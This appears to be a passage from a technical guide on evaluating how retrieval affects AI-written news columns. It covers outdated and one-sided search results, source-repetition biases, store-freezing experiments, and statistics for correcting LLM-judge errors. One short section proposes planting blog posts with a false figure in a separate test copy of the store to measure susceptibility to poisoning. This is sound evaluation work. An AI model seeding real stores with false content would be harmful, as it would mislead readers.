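Ahmed and colleagues put the old document into the prompt themselves. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied how often a search engine would retrieve such documents. The team built a store of 219,463 documents from monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, with both old and new versions of articles, and tested retrieval from it with 10,000 questions whose answers had changed.

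A keyword search that ignored dates put a current passage among the top five results for 87% of the questions and an outdated one for 88%. The current and outdated versions of an article are usually very similar, so both match the query about equally well. Ranking by meaning doesn't reliably keep out outdated passages either. Of the two meaning-based models that Ouyang and colleagues compared, the one that found more current passages also found more outdated ones.

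They also measured the damage when the model received both versions. Each prompt below contains three passages, and the only change is that an outdated passage replaces an irrelevant one:

| | Correct answers, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong answers, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
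| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty. These errors occurred even though the prompt gave the current date and each document's date, and told the model to prefer the newest information.

Search models have other biases that could favour old facts. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) found that eight models ranked a passage higher if it named an answer they already rated as likely. A search model trained before an election might therefore rank stories about the former mayor above stories about the new one, although the study did not test this. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that meaning-based search can also rank short passages and literal word matches above passages that contain the evidence.

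Ahmed et al. and Ouyang et al. both tested question answering, so the size of the effect in commentary is unmeasured. It could be smaller, because a columnist can leave out a doubtful figure or present it as history, whereas a model asked a question is expected to answer it. It could also be larger, because a column contains many factual claims and nobody asks the model to reconsider each one. The older Wikipedia versions are also more similar to the current ones than old news stories are to new ones, which makes the search task unusually hard.

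### Searches that agree with the column

A set of passages can all be current and still be one-sided. As with Xinyu's searches, a query that states the column's own argument, such as "higher fares drive bus passengers away", tends to favour passages that agree with it. Every claim in the resulting column could have a sound source even though the search missed the evidence against that argument.

The wording of a single query may have only a modest effect. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 3,723 pairs of questions, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning question about the same news story from the same angle. One pair asked how a higher minimum wage would benefit low-income workers and what it would cost small businesses. All six search methods returned more articles that shared the question's political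 lean.

The gaps ranged from 0.023 to 0.045 on a scale from −1 (only left-leaning articles in the top ten) to +1 (only right-leaning ones). Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one moves the score by 0.2, so the gaps amount to one such swap in every four to nine pairs. However, an article's political lean is only a rough guide to whether it supports a particular argument. Tang and colleagues used questions, and flat assertions might shift the results more.

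Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, searched Google for opposite statements, such as that the sweetener aspartame is safe and that it is harmful. The two searches returned many of the same pages.

The effect can grow when a system searches several times, because the first passages influence later queries. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, ran a public research agent on 36 tasks with a fixed set of documents for each. The search ranked documents supporting the claim first in one condition and opposing documents first in the other. By the fourth search, the queries differed in 64% of the paired runs.

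Xiao and colleagues scored each document from −1 to +1 according to which side it supported and how strongly. After the agent had read two documents, their average score differed by 0.58 between the two rankings. In 49% of runs, the documents it had read pointed in a different direction from the full set. Real search engines don't sort results by stance, so these rankings exaggerate the problem, and two documents can be unrepresentative by chance. Still, an agent's citations could all be accurate under either ranking, and a citation check would not reveal the difference.

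Finished answers can also be well supported but one-sided. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 debate questions to AI research tools in August 2025. They called an answer one-sided unless it included statements both for and against. The five tools in "deep research" or similar modes gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of the questions. Only 12.5% of GPT-5's relevant statements lacked support in the sources it listed, but 55% of its answers were one-sided, the lowest rate of the five.

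Many of those questions were leading. One, about why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, invited a list of reasons. A request for a column against a fare rise is just as leading, so the results give reason to expect similar problems in commentary, though the products have changed since.

### Running the opposite query

An evaluator can measure what a one-sided search leaves out:

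1. For each supporting argument, write an opposite query and a neutral one. For the Calder column, these could be "bus passengers unaffected by fare rise" and "effect of fares on bus passenger numbers".
2. Run both queries and the original on the same store, with the same date limit, and combine the results. If the original and opposite queries return nearly the same passages, add queries about specific rival explanations, such as "Calder roadworks bus delays 2024".
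3. Have a person who hasn't read the drafts list the relevant contrary facts and confirm each one with a source.
4. Mark which of these facts each draft mentions, including any it mentions only to rebut.
5. For each missing fact, check whether it was in the passages the model received.

The omission rate is the number of contrary facts left out of a draft divided by the number found. Suppose the searches find four: the recovery in 2025, roadworks that delayed buses for much of 2024, a nearby city that lost 12% of its passengers without raising fares, and a survey in which most former passengers gave another reason for leaving. A draft that mentions only the roadworks has an omission rate of 75%. If the original query did not retrieve the survey or the figure for the nearby city, better queries could help. If the prompt included the recovery but the draft left it out, the writing instructions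 need revision.

A columnist is supposed to argue one side and doesn't have to give the council equal space. The Calder column can leave out the argument that higher fares would pay for new buses, but it can't fairly cite the 18% loss as proof of lasting damage without mentioning the recovery. The list should therefore contain only facts that would change how a reader understands a claim in the column. Editors will disagree about some of these, so two people should draw up the list separately.

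### Weak sources and repeated claims

Early research suggested that language models were little influenced by the signs of quality that people look for. In a 2024 experiment, Wan and colleagues gave GPT-4 and several other models pairs of web paragraphs with opposite answers to a contentious question, and recorded which answer each model gave. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone to a paragraph had little effect or made the model less likely to choose that paragraph's answer. Adding a line saying that the text was about the question made the model more likely to choose it. The models did not see web addresses or publication dates, so the experiment tested only the effect of the text itself.

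Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how the publisher affects which information a model prefers. They gave 13 openly available models two conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and organisations, each attributed to an invented source. Eleven of the models preferred information from government agencies and newspapers to information from named individuals and social media users.

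That order is reasonable, but repetition could reverse it. When Schuster and colleagues printed the same social media user's table twice, all the models moved towards its answer, by about 30 percentage points on average, and preferred it to the government's. Naming two users above a single copy of the table moved them only about 6 points, so repeating the text had a much larger effect than increasing the number of users named. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference.

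Stores of news articles contain a lot of repetition because many websites copy the same wire story or press release. If five sites reprint a wrong count and the transit agency publishes its own count once, most of the text that the search adds to the prompt may contain the mistake. The models tested had to choose between two answers without reasoning first, so a current model writing a column may be less susceptible to this repetition.

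*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) examines a tendency of meaning-based search models to favor AI-generated passages. It cites earlier work that linked this tendency to predictable wording. If a search ranks a machine-written event summary, like those in Xinyu's store, above the original report, any invented detail in the summary is more likely to reach the column.

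An evaluator can add one blog post with a false figure of 28% to a copy of the store and generate the Calder draft again. The evaluator can then generate a third draft with three near-identical posts in the store to test whether repetition changes the result. The altered copies need to stay separate from the store that journalists use.

### Freezing the store at four dates

To measure the effect of age, an evaluator can make copies of the store as it stood one day, one month, one year and three years before publication. Everything else stays the same for every draft. For a Calder column published on November 20, 2026, the copies would hold different evidence about fares:

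| Store frozen on | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | The 18% loss, the 2025 recovery, the new passenger survey and the council's forecast |
| October 20, 2026 | The 18% loss and the 2025 recovery |
| November 20, 2025 | The 18% loss only |
| November 20, 2023 | Nothing on the effects of the January 2024 fare rise |

Each record has to appear as it read on the freezing date, since later edits could add newer information. The copies should also cover equal periods, such as the five years before each freezing date. Otherwise, the older copies will be smaller, and the experiment will test size as well as age. Sixty events would require 300 drafts, including one per event written without retrieval for comparison.

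The evaluator then measures the superseded share, as defined for timeliness, along with support and the omission rate. Different failures should leave different patterns:

| Failure | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| The store lacks recent material | Few superseded items with the one-day store, and more as the store gets older |
| The search misses newer passages | Many superseded items even with the one-day store, and no newer passage in the prompt |
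| The model misuses what it receives | Many superseded items with the one-day store, although the newer passage is in the prompt |
| Old passages displace correct knowledge | More superseded items with the one-year or three-year store than without retrieval |
| The model ignores the passages | Similar evidence in all five drafts |
| The search is one-sided | A high omission rate with every store, which falls when the model also receives results from the opposite query |
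| The sources are weak | The passages support the claims but independent sources don't, whatever the age of the store |

Some increase with the store's age is unavoidable, because no system can retrieve a report that isn't in its store. The one-day store is the best test of the search and the model, since it contains both the old and the new evidence. If very recent reports contain errors that later ones correct, independent support would be lower with the one-day store than with the one-month store.

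The comparison with the no-retrieval draft comes closest to the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues. This comparison works only for facts the model could have learned in training, so the evaluator should report results separately for events before and after the training cutoff. For a model with a cutoff in January 2026, a store frozen in November 2023 is more than two years behind the model's knowledge.

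A text-only judge can score the same drafts. If its evidence score stays level from the one-day store to the three-year store while the superseded share rises, the judge is not detecting stale evidence.

### Remedies and their costs

A date filter removes every record older than a set limit. It is simple and works well for monthly statistics, but a two-year limit would also remove the 2018 court ruling on consultation, which still binds Calder's council. Separate limits for statistics, quotations and laws would avoid some of these losses, provided the store labels each passage with the kind of evidence it contains.

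Re-ranking by recency keeps old records but moves newer ones up the list. When Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for age, the share of questions with an outdated passage in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current passage also fell, from 87% to 70%. A newsroom that re-ranks this way should therefore check how much useful evidence it loses.

Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that gave equal weight to recency and similarity in meaning, with a small bonus for text that mentioned a replacement. With correct dates, it reduced the rate at which outdated documents led models to wrong answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in four tests, but the rate was still above 50% in all four. Without dates, the gains were small or absent, and with wrong dates the re-ranker never selected the current document. This is a realistic risk because web pages can show misleading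 "last updated" dates.

The order of the passages in the prompt also matters, but the best order depends on the model. Given one current and one outdated passage, Llama-3.1-70B answered 90% of the questions correctly when the current passage came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen2.5-7B did better when the current passage came last, with 70% correct compared with 42% when it came first.

In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, an explicit validity note, such as "superseded on February 12, 2026 by the count for 2025", produced the largest improvement for the big models. The main drawback is that someone has to link each new release to the records it replaces. An incomplete set of notes can also mislead, as Shah and colleagues found with LLM judges. Those who maintain the store should therefore mark only passages whose replacement is confirmed.

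Running opposite queries roughly doubles the number of searches and takes up room in the prompt. It may also produce a column that hedges every point, unless the prompt includes instructions to keep the argument and address the most important contrary facts. Removing duplicate stories takes fewer resources, but the program has to distinguish copies of a press release from separate reports that confirm the same figure. If it deletes the separate reports, the store loses some of its best evidence that the figure is right.

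## Deciding whether a measured difference is real

Suppose that in the plan for 60 events, the retrieval drafts score half a point higher for evidence than the no-retrieval drafts. Retrieval may have caused the gap, but the 60 events may happen to favour retrieval, or the judge may make different mistakes on the two kinds of draft. A confidence interval shows how much of the gap could come from the choice of events. It can't reveal the judge's mistakes, so the newsroom also needs human labels to check the judge's scores.

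### One event, one observation

The newsroom wants to know how retrieval will affect columns about future events, and it is using a sample of 60 events to estimate this. Scoring every draft 100 times would measure those drafts very precisely but add little information about next month's columns.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models by their score difference on each question, and the same reasoning applies to two drafts about the same event. An event with plenty of published statistics tends to produce good evidence in both drafts, and an obscure one tends to produce weak evidence in both. Subtracting one score from the other removes this shared difficulty:

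variance of the differences = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Suppose the scores in each condition have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the correlation between the two conditions is 0.5. The gap has a margin of error of 0.54 points if the newsroom treats the drafts as two unrelated sets of 60, but 0.39 points if it compares them in pairs. Without pairing, it would need about 120 events to get the same precision.

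Researchers don't always use this advantage. *Asking For An Old Friend* put the same legal questions to models with and without retrieval, but compared the scores using Welch's t-test, which treats the two sets as unrelated. The largest differences were clear anyway, but an unpaired test can miss smaller ones.

Claims from the same draft are not independent either. If the search returns the wrong year's report on Calder's buses, five claims may fail together. With 10 checked claims per draft, 60 events give 600 claims per condition. If the correlation between two claims in the same draft is 0.2, those 600 claims carry as much information as 600 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 214, independent claims.

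The size of this effect varies. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error (roughly half the margin of error). On RACE-H, a similar test, it increased the standard error by only about 10%. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research proposals in groups that shared the same background literature. Allowing for the groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the ranking of models.

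The simplest solution is to subtract one draft's support rate from the other's and keep that single number for each event. Events can also form groups. Three editorials about the same bus strike will share sources, so the evaluator should average them or keep only one. Such links are easy to overlook. *JudgeSense* (2026) corrects an earlier analysis that relied on item names and missed the shared sources in two of its four tasks, although the correction changed no conclusion.

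### The interval for a paired difference

With one difference per event, the 95% confidence interval is:

mean difference ± *t* × *s* ÷ √*n*

Here *n* is the number of events, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, and *t* is a multiplier that depends on *n* (2.02 for 41 events and 2.00 for 60). If the newsroom repeated the experiment many times with new events, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average difference. An interval that excludes zero is evidence that the difference is not due to chance alone.

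In the Xinyu test, the full store raised the evidence score by 1.81 points and timeliness by 0.45. Wu and colleagues don't report how much the differences varied between articles, so *s* has to be an assumption. Here are the results for two assumed values:

| Assumed standard deviation | Margin for 41 events | Evidence gain | Timeliness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | ±0.32 | 1.49 to 2.13 | 0.13 to 0.77 |
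| 1.5 | ±0.47 | 1.34 to 2.28 | −0.02 to 0.92 |

The evidence gain is clear in both rows. It would remain clear for any standard deviation below about 5.7, and a larger one is very unlikely on a 10-point scale. The timeliness gain is clear only if the standard deviation is below about 1.4. That is plausible because both averages were close to the maximum, but confirming it requires the individual scores. The 0.27 points that books added to the evidence score are a clear gain only if the standard deviation is below about 0.86.

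The table also assumes that the ablation covered all 41 events, which Wu and colleagues don't state. If the raters had scored timeliness for only 20 articles, the margin would be 0.47 even with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the gain of 0.45 would no longer exceed it.

Shares, such as the proportion of events in which the retrieval draft wins, need a different formula. If it wins in all 15 events, the usual formula gives 100% with no margin of error, while the Wilson interval gives about 80% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval for a single share. In the paper's simulations with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

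Many evaluators use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the result changes. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items because most versions are too narrow.

None of these intervals accounts for the choice of judge or the wording of its prompt. In two applications in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. A newsroom should therefore repeat the scoring with a second judge and a reworded prompt, and report whether the result changes.

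The study should also choose its main comparison in advance, because it will compare three pairs of conditions on several measures. Even if none of the differences were real, about one interval in 20 would exclude zero.

### How many events to use

Miller also gives a formula for the number of events needed to detect a difference of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a 95% interval, the formula is:

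*n* = 7.85 × *s*² ÷ (smallest difference worth detecting)²

If *s* is 1.5, detecting a gain of half a point takes 71 events. The 60 events in the plan are enough to detect a gain of about 0.54 points. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many events.

Writing several drafts per event and averaging their scores also helps, because part of *s*² comes from random variation between runs. If this variation accounts for 1.0 of the 2.25, writing two drafts in each condition reduces *s*² to 1.75, and the newsroom needs 55 events instead of 71. But it has to generate and score 220 drafts instead of 142, so new events are the better use of money unless they are expensive to prepare.

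### How a judge's errors shrink a gap

Suppose an LLM judge labels each claim as supported or unsupported. Its sensitivity is the share of supported claims that it labels correctly, and its specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it labels correctly. The rate it reports combines the supported claims it accepts with the unsupported claims it wrongly accepts:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

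Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have long used this formula for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

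Suppose the true support rate is 0.60 without retrieval and 0.80 with it, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7:

- No retrieval: 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.66
- Retrieval: 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.78

The gap measured with the judge is 0.12 instead of 0.20, because the judge's errors multiply the gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.6. The correction recovers the true values of 0.60 and 0.80. If the error rates are the same in both conditions and the factor is positive, the measured gap is too small, but the conditions are still in the right order.

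Specificity could fall to 0.5 for the no-retrieval drafts only, perhaps because their invented figures are plausible and no source directly contradicts them. The judge then reports 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.74 for those drafts, and the gap is only 0.04. At a specificity of 0.4 the gap would disappear, and below that the no-retrieval drafts would score higher.

Using the old specificity of 0.7 for both conditions doesn't solve the problem. It corrects 0.74 to 0.73, so the estimated gap is 0.07. The newsroom has to measure the judge's errors separately in each condition.

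### Evidence that error rates differ

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, a legal expert rescored 192 answers to 48 questions, one from each of four methods per question. The judge's agreement with the expert had a kappa of 0.733 to 0.805 for answers based on a curated collection of statutes, but only 0.593 to 0.639 for answers written without retrieval or with web search. With one expert and 48 answers per method, some of the gap may be chance, and kappa doesn't show whether the judge scored too high or too low. Still, a newsroom would want to compare conditions like these, and the judge seems to have been less reliable in some of them than in others.

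von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, measured the direction of the errors. Three models answered questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from two Wikipedia articles, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The true rates below are for a search that combined word matching with similarity of meaning:

| Model | Truly correct | Judged correct | Wrong answers that the judge accepted |
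|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 33% | 52% | 32% |
| Gemma3 12B | 32% | 55% | 38% |
| Apertus 8B | 30% | 57% | 43% |

The judge reversed the order of the models. (The paper's table of judge errors lists a true rate of 21% for all three, which doesn't fit the table's other columns. The rates above come from the paper's main results and do fit.) An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer, so the judge may have accepted some right answers that were worded differently. If one model's wording differed from the reference more often than the others' did, that would explain part of the reversal.

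A correction can make matters worse if it assumes equal error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers:

| Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in percentage points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
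|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate human labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The first two rows have the wrong sign, and their confidence intervals exclude zero. The last row, which uses a different correction method, has the right sign but overstates the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model and the difference between models, and making weaker claims when that value is low or the difference is large.

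### Why a correlation on 30 articles is not enough

Wu and colleagues used the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores to validate GPT-4 as a judge, but that correlation can stay high even when the judge's scores for one condition are consistently too high.

Suppose people give retrieval and no-retrieval drafts the same average score, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each condition. The judge gives the same scores as they do, except that it adds one point to every retrieval draft. In an equal mix of the two kinds of draft, the judge's scores have a 0.95 correlation with people's scores, but the judge's scores still show a one-point gain from retrieval that doesn't exist.

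The correlation of 0.66 on evidence is also imprecise because it comes from 30 articles, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.82. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the 30 came from Xinyu without its store, so the sample may include few or none of those drafts, which matter most for the ablation.

Arawjo shows the danger with real data. Six LLM judges scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Their average score agreed with human ratings at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which researchers usually call "substantial". A standard test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between the topics (*p* = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for the same essays showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). The judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06, which was enough to produce a false finding with 860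 essays.

In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of a false finding was often highest when agreement on rating scales was between 0.80 and 0.90. A judge with a consistent bias and little random error can agree closely with people and still reliably produce a false difference.

### Combining human and judge labels

A newsroom that has human scores for some of its drafts can combine them with the judge's scores to get a better estimate than either gives alone. Prediction-powered inference does this by taking the judge's result for all the drafts and subtracting its average error on the drafts that people also scored. Suppose the judge's scores show a gain of 1.5 points across 60 events. For 30 of those events, human scores show a gain of 1.0 and the judge's show 1.6. The judge overstated the gain by 0.6 points on those 30, so the corrected estimate is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. The confidence interval must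 account for the uncertainty in the 0.6 correction. A refined version of the method also gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict human scores poorly.

Here is how the methods compare in the example where specificity falls to 0.5 for no-retrieval drafts. The judge labels 600 claims in each condition, people label 200 of them chosen at random, and the true gap is 0.20. The margins treat claims as independent, so real ones would be wider:

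| Method | Expected gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 0.04 | ±0.05 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, measured separately in each condition | 0.20 | ±0.19 |
| Human labels only | 0.20 | ±0.09 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.20 | ±0.08 |

The uncorrected result looks the most precise but is badly wrong. The sensitivity and specificity formula is right on average, but it magnifies small errors in the estimated rates, and here it does worse than using only the human labels. The formula is more useful for understanding how a judge distorts a gap, or when the human labels come from other drafts on which the judge makes the same kinds of error.

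The judge adds little in this example because it is not very accurate. Using real labels, von Däniken and colleagues also found that adding 5,000 judge-labelled answers to 200 human-labelled ones narrowed the interval for the share of correct answers only from 12.5 to 11.5 percentage points. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that the squared correlation between judge and human scores should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 isn't worth using. In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the judge's score differences and the human score differences, which can be much lower than the correlation between the scores themselves.

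The correction depends on how the newsroom chooses the human-checked sample:

- **Draw events at random.** If an editor picks drafts where the judge looks wrong, the correction will be too large.
- **Score every condition for each chosen event.** The paired correction needs people's score differences as well as the judge's.
- **Hide the condition and the judge's label from the raters.** In *Verifiable by Construction*, two annotators labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's labels, and the paper prints the full tables of agreements and disagreements.
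- **Keep these drafts out of the judge's development.** If the newsroom adjusts the prompt until the judge agrees with these labels, the judge will look more accurate than it is.

Arawjo recommends human labels for at least 30 items per condition and sets 15 as the minimum. The plan for 60 events has people score drafts for only 15 of them. Scoring drafts for 30 events would be better, and would raise the number of human scores from 120 to 240.

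Specificity takes more labels to estimate than an overall score because only unsupported claims count toward it. If 80% of the claims in retrieval drafts are supported, a random sample of 100 will contain about 20 unsupported ones, and an estimated specificity of 0.7 will have a margin of about ±0.20. Checking more of the claims that the judge rejected would find more unsupported ones, but the analysis then has to weight the sample to match the full set.

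### What to report

A report on a retrieval ablation should include:

- the number of events, drafts and claims, how the newsroom chose the events, and any refusals or exclusions;
- the mean paired difference, its 95% interval and the standard deviation of the differences, with the scores for each event if possible;
- the main comparison chosen in advance, and every other comparison made;
- the exact versions, prompts and settings of the writing model and the judge;
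- how the newsroom selected the human-checked sample, what the raters could see, and how often they agreed with each other;
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each condition, and the results before and after correction.
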